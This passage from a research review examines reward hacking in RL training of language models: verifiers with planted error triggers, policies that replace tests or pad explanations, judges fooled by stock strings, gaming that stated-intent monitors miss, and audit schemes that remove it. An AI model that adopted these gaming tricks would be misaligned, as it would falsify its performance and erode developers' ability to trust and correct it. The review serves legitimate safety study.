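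A stronger argument for the probes is that they distinguished between checkpoints with similarly low rates of gaming. Among checkpoints where less than 5% of rollouts gamed the tests, those with a low PRIME score averaged 5% after another 20 steps, while those with a high score averaged 37%. However, high scores tend to come later in training, so the step number alone might also have separated these checkpoints. A fair test would compare the probes with that simpler predictor.

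The PRIME score measures whether a model can explain a trick, not whether it will use one. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests. Gaming fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the score stayed near 73%. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, gaming returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps the first time. A model's training history can therefore make gaming take over sooner, even when its current gaming rate is only 3%.

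Larger models gamed much more often in this setting. By the end of training, the gaming rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. But smaller models learned to game the tests in SimHack. Prime Intellect also found almost no difference between Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, where "silver" took off after 64 and 66 steps. Larger models may have an advantage only when a trick is hard to discover or carry out.

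### Estimating gaming that is too rare to see

If gaming happens once in a million rollouts, neither exposure nor the simulator helps much, because both need an estimate of the starting rate. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sampled from a second model that produces the event more often, then corrected for the difference.

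The second model was a copy of the one under study, fine-tuned on gaming solutions that included no written reasoning. EleutherAI had this copy reason about each problem and gave the first few words of its reasoning to the original model to continue. If the copy writes a certain opening once in 100 attempts and the original would write it once in a million, each gaming answer that follows this opening counts as one ten-thousandth of an answer.

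In tests on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the estimates were far too low when gaming was rare. At the earliest checkpoint, the model gamed about 0.03% of the time, but the estimate was 100,000 times smaller. The estimates came close to the actual rate only after gaming had become common enough to count directly, so a low estimate from this method is not evidence that a training run is safe.

The trend over the first three checkpoints was more informative. EleutherAI used it to perfectly separate the cases where a model later gamed a kind of verifier more than 10% of the time from those where it didn't. But this was an easy test. It used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on gaming examples.

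The estimates were low because the borrowed openings already discussed how to exploit the verifier, while most early gaming didn't begin that way. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 gaming answers had no word such as "exploit" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later checkpoint, when gaming was common. Early gaming looked mostly accidental, so a monitor that searches for stated intent could miss it while it is still rare.

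## Does a verifier's error rate tell you what training will do?

A verifier's error rate, which developers can measure before training, predicts how training will go fairly well when the errors are random, but badly when a policy can learn to trigger them. In one experiment, a verifier that accepted a random half of all wrong answers lowered a model's accuracy by about 3 points. The drop was 85 points with a verifier that accepted wrong answers only when they contained the word "python".

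### Arithmetic with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues ran that experiment on two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, using arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They planted one kind of error in the verifier at a time and also scored every rollout with an exact checker. They trained the models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four rollouts on each of 64 new problems per step, and then tested them on 500 further problems.

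| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
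| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort these results into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, accuracy stays below that of error-free training for much of the run but ends close to it. Both random verifiers in the table have a J of 0.5, for which Rad and colleagues predict slower learning in the right direction. Qwen nearly caught up within 500 steps. OLMo fits the delay category less well, because it was still 13.5 points short when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

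Systematic false negatives also delayed learning. When the verifier rejected a common way of formatting the answer, the models first abandoned that format and then learned normally. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic because they had found ways to get answers accepted. If a verifier rejected every answer to one type of problem, the policy could learn nothing from those problems.

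In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stops short. With the tolerance errors, the false-positive rate rose to near 100% by about step 50. That took at most a tenth of the run, so the rise was sudden by the measure defined earlier. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, which left little to learn from. About two-thirds of Qwen's answers were correct by the end, so gaming made up about a third of rollouts, even with a false-positive rate near 100%.

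The plateau may also overstate how much training improved Qwen's arithmetic. Without any training, Qwen scored 53.3% when the researchers made its sampling less random, so much of its rise from 20.6% to 69.2% could reflect more consistent output.

In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero. The models rewarded for "python" began writing Python-like code and, without running it, gave an arbitrary number as the result. Qwen solved 86.2% of problems at least once in 16 attempts before training and 4.0% after. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly.

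The same three patterns appeared with three random seeds, with two other variants of GRPO and in a 250-step run of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3. But a verifier's effect can depend on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the loophole did not harm it. Tolerance errors harmed it more than they harmed the other models, and every tolerance except the narrowest, 0.01%, led to collapse.

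### A narrower band that did more harm

Egashira and colleagues also halved the tolerance band, so that the verifier accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. The new band lies inside the old one, so its false-positive rate started lower, but training still ended worse, especially for OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 1,000 and a model's guesses scatter around it with a standard deviation of 40. If the checker accepts anything from 900 to 1,100, about 99% of the guesses pass, and the model gains nothing by aiming elsewhere. If the checker accepts only 1,000 to 1,100, about half of them pass. Aiming at 1,050 would raise that to about 79%, so the narrower range rewards a consistent overestimate.

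### Conditional advantage

To explain why "python" and "Certainly" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues introduced conditional advantage. It measures whether outputs that contain a trigger tend to be better or worse than the other attempts at the same problem:

C(t) = average of A* over all outputs that contain trigger t

Here A* is the GRPO advantage an output would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A* is +1 for each correct rollout and −1 for each wrong one. A trigger's conditional advantage is the average A* of the rollouts that contain it. If the trigger appears in both correct rollouts and one wrong one, that average is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. If it appears in one correct rollout and both wrong ones, the average is −0.33. In practice, the average covers many problems.

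The researchers estimated this quantity for three-word phrases in 10,240 outputs from the untrained OLMo model. They then trained the model about 60 times, for up to 300 steps, each time with a different trigger phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
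| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The two most common phrases started at almost the same frequency but led to very different outcomes. "To the result" fits naturally into a worked addition, so the model could use it in every answer and still be right. Training plateaued because every answer passed. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

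Before training, about 84% of OLMo's answers were wrong, and 12.8% of its outputs contained the phrase that made the verifier accept wrong answers. The verifier's initial false-positive rate was therefore at most about 15%. Training with that verifier brought accuracy close to zero, while training with one that accepted a random 50% of wrong answers left the same model at 87.4% accuracy.

Among the rarer phrases, "add the first" spread along with correct answers and led to a plateau, while "let me verify" faded and did no harm. Competition with correct answers is a more likely reason for the fading than the one Egashira and colleagues give, which is that the true reward did not reinforce such phrases. Training used the flawed verifier, which rewarded "let me verify" every time. In the softmax model described earlier, the more common of two equally rewarded outputs spreads faster, and correct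 answers started at about 16% of outputs, compared with 5.9% for "let me verify". "Reason step by" started much closer to the share of correct answers, and repeating the prompt works the same way on every problem.

Conditional advantage resembles the leakage term in the analysis by Moya and colleagues, which also depends on how closely gaming and correctness are related. However, calculating it requires a perfect verifier or a sample of carefully checked answers. The evidence for it comes only from phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs at the start of training, with one run for each. Even the rarest phrase was initially more than fifty times as common as test tampering in the first LeetCode experiment by Wong and colleagues, where gaming still took over.

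Egashira and colleagues use "Python" as an example of collapse from a very low initial false-positive rate. The example fits awkwardly with their explanation, under which a rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage should fade. They note that single words followed the pattern less consistently than three-word phrases.

A trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned a wrong answer its reward only 80% of the time, learning was slow but neither model fully collapsed. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, a wrong answer containing the word earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer earned 1, and the models did not exploit the word at all. The error rate therefore matters when the trigger stays the same, but it is much less useful for comparing different triggers.

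### Using the true verifier on some steps

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the flawed verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. For the tolerance errors and "Certainly", doing this on every tenth step turned the plateau into something closer to a delay. For "python", it only slowed the collapse slightly, but using the perfect verifier on every second step prevented it.

In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger, and the false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The models had learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then gave every rollout the same reward, which provided no learning signal, so nearly all the learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier. A model that solves most of its problems can therefore have a high false-positive rate late in training. Training can also collapse after starting with a low rate.

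### Measuring whether a verifier ranks answers correctly

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a November 2026 paper, proposes an audit that needs no policy. Its task involves access gates, which are programs that decide whether to allow an AI agent's request, such as sending an email. Each gate uses ten features of the request, including the user's role and the destination. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can find every smallest set of features that settles a given decision.

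The policy has to explain a gate's decision in two to four sentences. Apart from penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision, the true reward depends on precision P, the share of cited features that matter, and recall R, the share of a sufficient set that the explanation includes:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, for a true reward of 0.55. A flawed verifier gave it 1.00 because that verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, a test that a policy can pass by citing nearly every feature.

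Before training, the researchers scored prepared explanations with each verifier. Some explanations cited exactly the right features, and others were incomplete, padded, irrelevant or wrong about the decision. The selection error is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. The researchers also measured each verifier's average bias, calling it optimistic if it scored explanations too high and pessimistic if it scored them too low.

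They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps against each verifier. The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on 96 test cases. Two runs with the exact verifier raised this to an average of 0.871. In the next table, "damage" is the shortfall from 0.871. Verifiers with two runs have two values.

| Flaw in the verifier | Selection error | Average bias | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
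| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.179 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.158 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.051 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.193, 0.223 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.230 |
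| Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | −0.003, 0.031 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.027, 0.065 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.006 |

### Four patterns of behaviour

The policy gamed the first two verifiers by padding its explanations with extra features. In the two runs with the first verifier, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations became shorter, so a monitor that checked only length would have missed the change. In the first of these runs, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on the test cases while the true reward fell to 0.667. This was only 0.064 below its starting value, so most of the damage was improvement that training failed to produce.

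The verifier that checked only the decision caused a different problem, which the paper calls starvation. The model almost always stated the right decision, so every explanation in a group usually earned full reward. Training made no update on 137 of the 150 steps, and the true reward ended at 0.714, slightly below where it began.

Random misreading weakened the training signal without giving the policy anything to exploit, a pattern the paper calls dilution. At misreading rates of 15% and 30%, the model still finished below its starting score, and the damage was about as large as from padding.

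The last three verifiers did little or no harm. The one with a missing rule gave scores about 0.3 to 0.4 too low, but it usually kept explanations in the right order. GRPO's advantages don't change when every reward in a group drops by the same amount. A missing rule can cause many factual errors. In one gate, removing the most important rule changed 10.1% of all decisions but produced a selection error of only 0.042.

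### Do optimistic errors do more damage?

Selection error alone doesn't rank the verifiers by damage. The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage than either padded verifier. The paper therefore multiplies selection error by the share of steps that produced an update, which a short trial run can estimate. On this basis, optimistic errors did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones.

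The ratio depends on that multiplication. Fitting the same 13 runs with selection error alone gives a slope of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses the order. Much of the reversal comes from the verifier that checked only the decision. Where selection error was about 0.2, padding and random misreading did similar damage, but the padding runs had updates on only about half to two-thirds of their steps. Optimistic errors therefore did more damage per update, but not clearly more over a whole run.

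A second implementation provides better evidence that optimism matters. Selection errors were again near 0.2, but the two verifiers that encouraged padding caused damage of 0.083 to 0.122, while random misreading of 15% of features caused damage of 0.012 to 0.018. The four patterns also reappeared.

The amount of damage did not replicate. The formula from the original runs predicted damage of 0.311 from the first verifier in the table and 0.389 from the one that checked only the decision. In the first replication, the damage was 0.084 and 0.033. Across ten replication runs, damage from the first verifier ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, well below the original average of 0.218. The researchers tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of parameters they trained, but none accounted for the difference. The audit can therefore identify a verifier that encourages padding,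 but it can't yet predict how much damage the padding will do.

### What the exact oracle adds

An exact oracle avoids the labelling errors that affect most programming studies, at least for the gates' decisions. It also scores every rollout, so the researchers could follow the true reward at each training step and connect the damage to a particular flaw. Because it checks the reasons as well as the decision, it can detect when a model's explanations get worse even though all its stated decisions are correct.

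The oracle is exact about the gates but not about language, because it relies on a program to identify which features an explanation cites. The researchers checked that program against a language model, not against human readers. The true reward also depends on the choice of how to weigh precision and recall. On five real access policies that the models had not trained on, the model that had learned to pad had the highest F₁, 0.779, because it cited nearly every relevant feature, which made up for its low precision. The differences between models were within the margin of error, but a developer looking only at F₁ would have had no reason to suspect the padding.

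### When an error rate is useful

An error rate is most useful when errors are random, because J then gives the direction of learning. When false negatives are systematic, a high rate can make the danger look greater than it is if the policy can easily change how it writes its answers.

For systematic false positives, it matters whether a policy can use the same trick on many tasks. In Zhang's experiment with short Python exercises, it apparently could not, and the audit before training was a good guide to what training would do. When one word or habit works on every task, as in the arithmetic experiments, a low initial error rate is little reassurance. The developer also needs to know how often the policy produces the trigger, how reliably the trigger earns reward, and whether it tends to appear with correct answers.

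A single accuracy figure can still rule out very poor verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which language-model judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Among better verifiers, accuracy is a weaker guide. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to recognise more of the correct answers that a rule-based checker had missed. Its precision also rose from 68% to 73%, but the policy learned to game the verifier. The policy's best average score on mathematics tests was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% using the same verifier without fine-tuning.

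Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting false positives and false negatives separately, measured on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. In the tolerance experiments, those measurements would have shown the rise to nearly 100%, but only after it had happened. Egashira and colleagues saw that rise within the first 50 steps, so a developer who wanted to stop it would have needed to check much earlier.

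## How far does a stronger verifier delay or prevent gaming?

Developers who find that a policy can game a verifier usually try to strengthen the verifier. They might close a whole class of error, make the verifier more accurate in general, or recheck some accepted answers with a better verifier. In controlled runs, closing a class of error kept that kind of gaming near zero throughout training, while improving general accuracy reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. Rechecks removed gaming that had already spread, but they did so reliably only when the penalty for failing a recheck exceeded the reward.

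### Closing a class of error

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained models to find rules in toy problems about trains. Each problem describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The weak verifier checks whether the rule gives the right labels for those same trains, so a model can pass by listing the answers, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound".

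The stronger verifier renames every train and car, keeps their colours and other features, and applies the same rule to the renamed copy. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails because no train has those names any more.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one against a weak verifier and one against a stronger verifier, and tracked the rewards from both verifiers in each run. In the run trained against the weak verifier, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The weak verifier's reward then kept rising while the stronger verifier's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run trained against the stronger verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

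If every accepted answer earned the full 10 points, a gap of 3.5 would mean that about 35% of rollouts gamed the weak check. The paper describes the divergence as sharp, but the gap was still widening when training stopped. If the gap grew steadily from step 250, it took about 200 steps, or 40% of the run, to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. That is between sudden and gradual by the cut-offs suggested earlier.

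A single run with each verifier would normally be weak evidence, since in the LeetCode experiments gaming sometimes took over in one run but not in an identical one. But chance probably doesn't explain the difference here, because a list of names can never earn reward from the stronger verifier.

The near-zero gap is weaker evidence against other kinds of gaming. The renamed copy supplied both the reward and the measure of gaming, so a trick that still works after renaming would count as a correct answer. For example, a long rule that describes each eastbound train by its own combination of features would pass both checks without capturing the pattern.

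Language-model judges have the same problem. In the ten-seed experiments on mathematics problems described earlier, some policies collapsed into empty answers that the judge accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that after the judge was fine-tuned on short strings known to fool it, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen across two datasets recurred. But a later search found other strings that got wrong answers past the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time. The policies had not found these strings during training, but a longer run or a different policy might.

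Developers can sometimes eliminate a class of error with very little work. Making test files read-only stops a policy from editing them, and renaming the trains takes only a text substitution and a second run of the same check. Both fixes require developers to know what the gaming answers have in common.

### A more accurate judge

An obvious remedy for gaming is a verifier that makes fewer mistakes of every kind. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using language models rather than programs as verifiers. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to answer questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. The verifier judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the combined weight of those criteria as a share of the total.

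The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The runs within each subject were otherwise the same. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers for comparison, but its grades did not affect the reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated how many of these the panel unanimously rejected:

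exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Judge and subject | Agreement with the panel's majority | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

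These percentages leave out every criterion the policy already met at the previous check, so they are not gaming rates. They can also rise without any increase in gaming. For example, 100 new credits might include 39 wrong ones. If wrong credits stay at 39 while deserved ones fall from 61 to 21, the exploitation rate rises from 39% to 65%. A fall in deserved credits probably explains part of the reported rise, since the panel's scores levelled off under the weak judge. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the paper also reports that training produced more wrong credits.

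HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, supports the comparison. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

The pattern under the weak medical judge recurred with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. A more capable policy therefore did not avoid the problem, though each setting had only one run.

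The strong judge's advantage may be smaller than its agreement with the panel suggests. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, it scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that weighs passes and fails equally, about the same as the panel members. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. If these scores hold for the training questions, a modest improvement in accuracy was enough to remove the upward trend.

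The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that an answer only implied, and accepted a related point in place of the required one.

These habits make the study relevant to checkers that are programs as well. A judge that accepts half of a two-part criterion will do so on many questions, so the policy can learn one way of answering and use it repeatedly. Strengthening a program should have a similar effect if its flaw also recurs across tasks. The study is less relevant to unrelated gaps in the tests for different problems, such as those in Zhang's comparison of MBPP and MBPP+ rewards, where gaming did not grow and better tests therefore had no growth to prevent.

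A more accurate judge also can't fix an incomplete rubric. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. After a model was trained with the strong medical judge, the panel models preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. Overall quality in medicine still fell less with the strong judge, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, compared with 2.3 points with the weak judge.

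### When a stronger judge hides the gaming

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't, and evaluated the trained policies with a larger judge that did not supply the reward. By that judge's ratings, policies trained against judges without reasoning gamed them severely. Policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster.

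Gupta and Joshi note that the policies' answers also fooled the larger judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. The rapid improvement, which looks like a success for the stronger judges, may therefore have been the point at which gaming took over, with both judges scoring it as progress. A stronger verifier can make gaming harder to measure, because researchers then need a still better one to detect what remains.

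### Better tests and answer checkers

Studies that strengthen the verifier usually report how well the trained model performs, but not how often it gamed the verifier during training. The performance gains are often small. According to Gupta and Joshi, an answer checker called xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points. Rule-based checkers such as Math-Verify err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so much of xVerify's extra accuracy came from accepting those answers, which has little to do with gaming.

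The gains can be larger when the weaker verifier is a small model. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Plesner and colleagues, a policy's best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The policy with the smaller verifier plateaued, but these scores don't show how much of the difference came from gaming.

For programming, *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) compared training with 16 newly generated tests per problem to training with 16 existing ones. The new tests led to better results on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, but the two runs also used different software to isolate the code, and the researchers selected the 3,000 training problems separately for each set of tests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) replaced about 100 rather similar tests per problem with about 200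 more varied ones. It reports fewer false positives and better generalisation, and attributes the improvement to both the variety and the number of tests.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that accuracy on separate problems dropped suddenly partway through training when the training set included problems with weak tests. It attributes the drop to rewarding wrong programs that passed those tests. But the added data was unfiltered and also changed the mix of problems, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of test quality.

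### Rechecking some of the accepted answers

A better verifier may be too slow or expensive to run on every rollout. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to run it on only some of them. Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode problems where the model's code can replace the tests. The weak verdict comes from whichever tests run, even if the model wrote them, and the strong verdict comes from the real tests. They call a wrong answer that passes only the weak check a "strict hack".

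All runs started from a model that already gamed the tests in 24% of rollouts, and each run lasted 40 more steps. They therefore show whether a stronger verifier can remove gaming, but not whether it delays its start.

An accepted answer earns 3.5 points, and one that compiles but fails earns 0.5. When the strong verifier rejected an accepted answer, the researchers either cut its reward to 0.5 or gave it a penalty of −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above. The next table gives the results for the last ten steps when they rechecked every accepted answer.

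| Treatment of rejected answers | Strict gaming | All rollouts that replaced the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No rechecks, one run | 53.4% | 98.3% |
| Reward replaced, three runs | 21.1%, 1.4%, 8.4% | 43.0%, 1.8%, 15.1% |
| Penalty, three runs | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.12%, 0%, 0% |

Replacing the reward left some gaming because of how GRPO scores rollouts. Suppose four of 16 rollouts game the tests and the other 12 fail honestly. Under the weak verdict, each gaming rollout gets an advantage of +1.68 and each honest failure gets −0.56 (using the paper's standard deviation, which divides by 15 rather than 16). Replacing the four gaming rewards with 0.5 makes all 16 rewards equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The penalty reverses the original advantages, to −1.68 for gaming and +0.56 for honest failures.

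With the replaced reward, training therefore discourages gaming only when a group also contains a correct answer, which raises the group's average reward. Even then, a correct answer that needlessly replaces the tests gets full reward. Such answers made up 16.3% of rollouts in the run with the most remaining gaming.

Replacing the reward on every accepted answer amounts to switching to the strong verifier. In two of the three runs, gaming had fallen well below its starting level by the end, and more training might have removed the rest. Gaming also fell greatly, but did not disappear, when Beigi and colleagues switched a model to complete tests. Preventing gaming by using the strong verifier from the start should be easier than removing it later, because a gaming rollout would never score higher than an honest failure and training would have no habit to undo.

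### Which answers to recheck, and how many

The audit budget is the share of accepted answers sent to the strong verifier at each step. With a limited budget, the choice of which answers to audit had a large effect, even when every rejected answer received the same penalty.

| Audit budget | Answers rechecked | Strict gaming in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Groups with the fewest accepted answers | 0% to 0.2%, three runs |
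| 33% | Groups chosen at random | 36% to 52%, three runs |
| 33% | Single answers chosen at random | 46% to 56%, three runs |
| 20% | Groups with the fewest accepted answers | 0.1% and 0.3%, two runs |
| 10% | Groups with the fewest accepted answers | 40% and 45%, two runs |

Groups with few accepted answers matter most because GRPO gives a gaming rollout its largest advantage when few others in its group pass. Targeting these groups also cut the total number of rechecks to about half that of the random methods, because as gaming declined, there were fewer accepted answers and the recheck budget shrank.

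Targeting the rechecks did not help when the researchers only replaced the reward. In single runs that rechecked eight groups per step, gaming ended at 46% with targeted groups and 42% with random ones. With the penalty, gaming in the targeted version ended at 0.04%.

The jump between budgets of 10% and 20% resembles a threshold. Training discourages the gaming that rechecks catch but reinforces the gaming they miss, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Li and colleagues estimated the difference between these effects from the starting model's answers, and the sign of that difference correctly predicted whether gaming would disappear or persist in 33 of 39 runs. They did not compare these predictions with those of a simpler method.

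The threshold also depends on the correction. In a single run with a budget of 10%, making the correction about three times as strong removed gaming. Lowering the penalty to −11.5 only delayed it. Gaming fell to 2% around steps 16 to 20, rose to about 10% by step 40, and reached 45% within ten steps of further training.

Targeted rechecks also worked in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic setting from Khalifa and colleagues. With a recheck budget of 28%, the gaming rate late in the first run was 0.08%, compared with 50% when the researchers chose which groups to recheck at random. In three runs, accuracy on new problems stayed within about two percentage points of the accuracy achieved by rechecking everything.

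A correction based on the method of Moya and colleagues failed in the same setting, with gaming at 65% late in training. The original method had worked on a simple digit task while auditing only a quarter of accepted answers. Li and colleagues had to adapt it because the original made their policy collapse within one step, so their result is a poor test of the original. It is still a reason to doubt that results on the digit task carry over directly to larger models.

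### Easy problems can hide the habit

Li and colleagues also tested their trained models on 353 new LeetCode problems, which they divided into thirds by how often the starting model had solved each one. For the models trained with random group rechecks, strict gaming rose from 1.9% on the easiest third to 31.8% on the hardest. But these models replaced the tests on 98.6% of attempts at the easiest third and 94.0% at the hardest, even though they usually solved the easiest problems as well.

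A developer who counted only wrong answers on easy problems would therefore have found little gaming in a model that tampered almost every time. Measured gaming could rise suddenly if the same model were given harder problems, without further training. In the models trained with full rechecks and replaced rewards, strict gaming also rose with difficulty, from 0.2% to 4.5%. With targeted rechecks and the penalty, both gaming and attempts stayed below 0.2% even on the hardest third of problems.

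### Later onset or a lower final rate?

The clearest evidence is about the final rate of gaming. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies of up to 1.5 billion parameters against judges of up to 8 billion, in 12 combinations with two to four runs each. Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones were generally gamed less at the end of training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within a model family, the policy also fooled the larger judge less.

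The results are less clear on when gaming starts. One theory is that it starts sooner when the policy is more capable relative to its judge. Two comparisons specified in advance contradicted this theory, but 12 combinations were too few to settle whether the judge's accuracy or the difference in capability matters more.

The replicator model described earlier suggests that a stronger verifier could either delay or prevent gaming, depending on whether the policy can solve the task. Suppose the stronger verifier always accepts correct answers but accepts the gaming answer only half the time, at random. The gaming answer then earns an average reward of 0.5, less than a correct answer earns but more than a failed one.

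| Task at the start | Gaming always accepted | Gaming accepted half the time |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answers, 1% gaming | Takes over completely | Takes over completely, but needs twice as long |
| 0.1% correct, 1% gaming | Ends at 91% | Peaks at 14%, then dies out |
| 10% correct, 1% gaming | Ends at 9% | Peaks at 1.6%, then dies out |

The stronger verifier only delays gaming on tasks that the policy can't solve, but on tasks the policy can sometimes solve, correct answers eventually become dominant. The model treats each task separately, so it doesn't account for gaming learned on impossible tasks possibly spreading to the others. It also assumes that the policy can't learn which gaming answers pass. If the verifier always blocked one version of a trick but missed another, the policy could shift to the version that passes.

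The experiments by Lyu and colleagues provide some support for the delay, since halving a trick's acceptance rate would halve its exposure and so roughly double the wait before its use rose sharply. But they compared tricks that judges accepted at different rates and did not test how strengthening a judge changed the timing.

No published experiment appears to train the same policy against several levels of test coverage and record when gaming becomes dominant at each level. Deng and colleagues varied the training setup in 33 ways across 325 runs, but did not use graded levels of coverage. Egashira and colleagues varied how reliably a planted trigger worked, and their models stopped exploiting it when it succeeded only half the time. But they planted that flaw in an arithmetic checker, and real test suites become stronger less uniformly.

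Zhao and colleagues tested three levels of test coverage with coding agents whose weights were fixed. The fullest level added visible tests that combined several features of a program, while the hidden tests stayed the same. This had mixed effects on the gap between visible and hidden scores. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that made conflicting demands on the same code. The researchers conclude that richer tests help when an agent can already do the work but lacks the right feedback, and can backfire when the work is too hard.

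## Do frontier models and large training runs show the same pattern?

Large models, including one with about a trillion parameters, also learn to game verifiers when training allows it. It is much less clear how fast this happens in commercial training, because AI companies rarely publish gaming rates by training step. Rates for finished models are far more common and range from under 1% to over 60%. But these rates measure gaming only at the end of training, after any fixes and further training by the company.

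### Anthropic's training environments and an open replication

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a Claude model on coding tasks from the environments that Anthropic uses to train its products. The model learned to game the verifiers and then misbehaved in other ways too.

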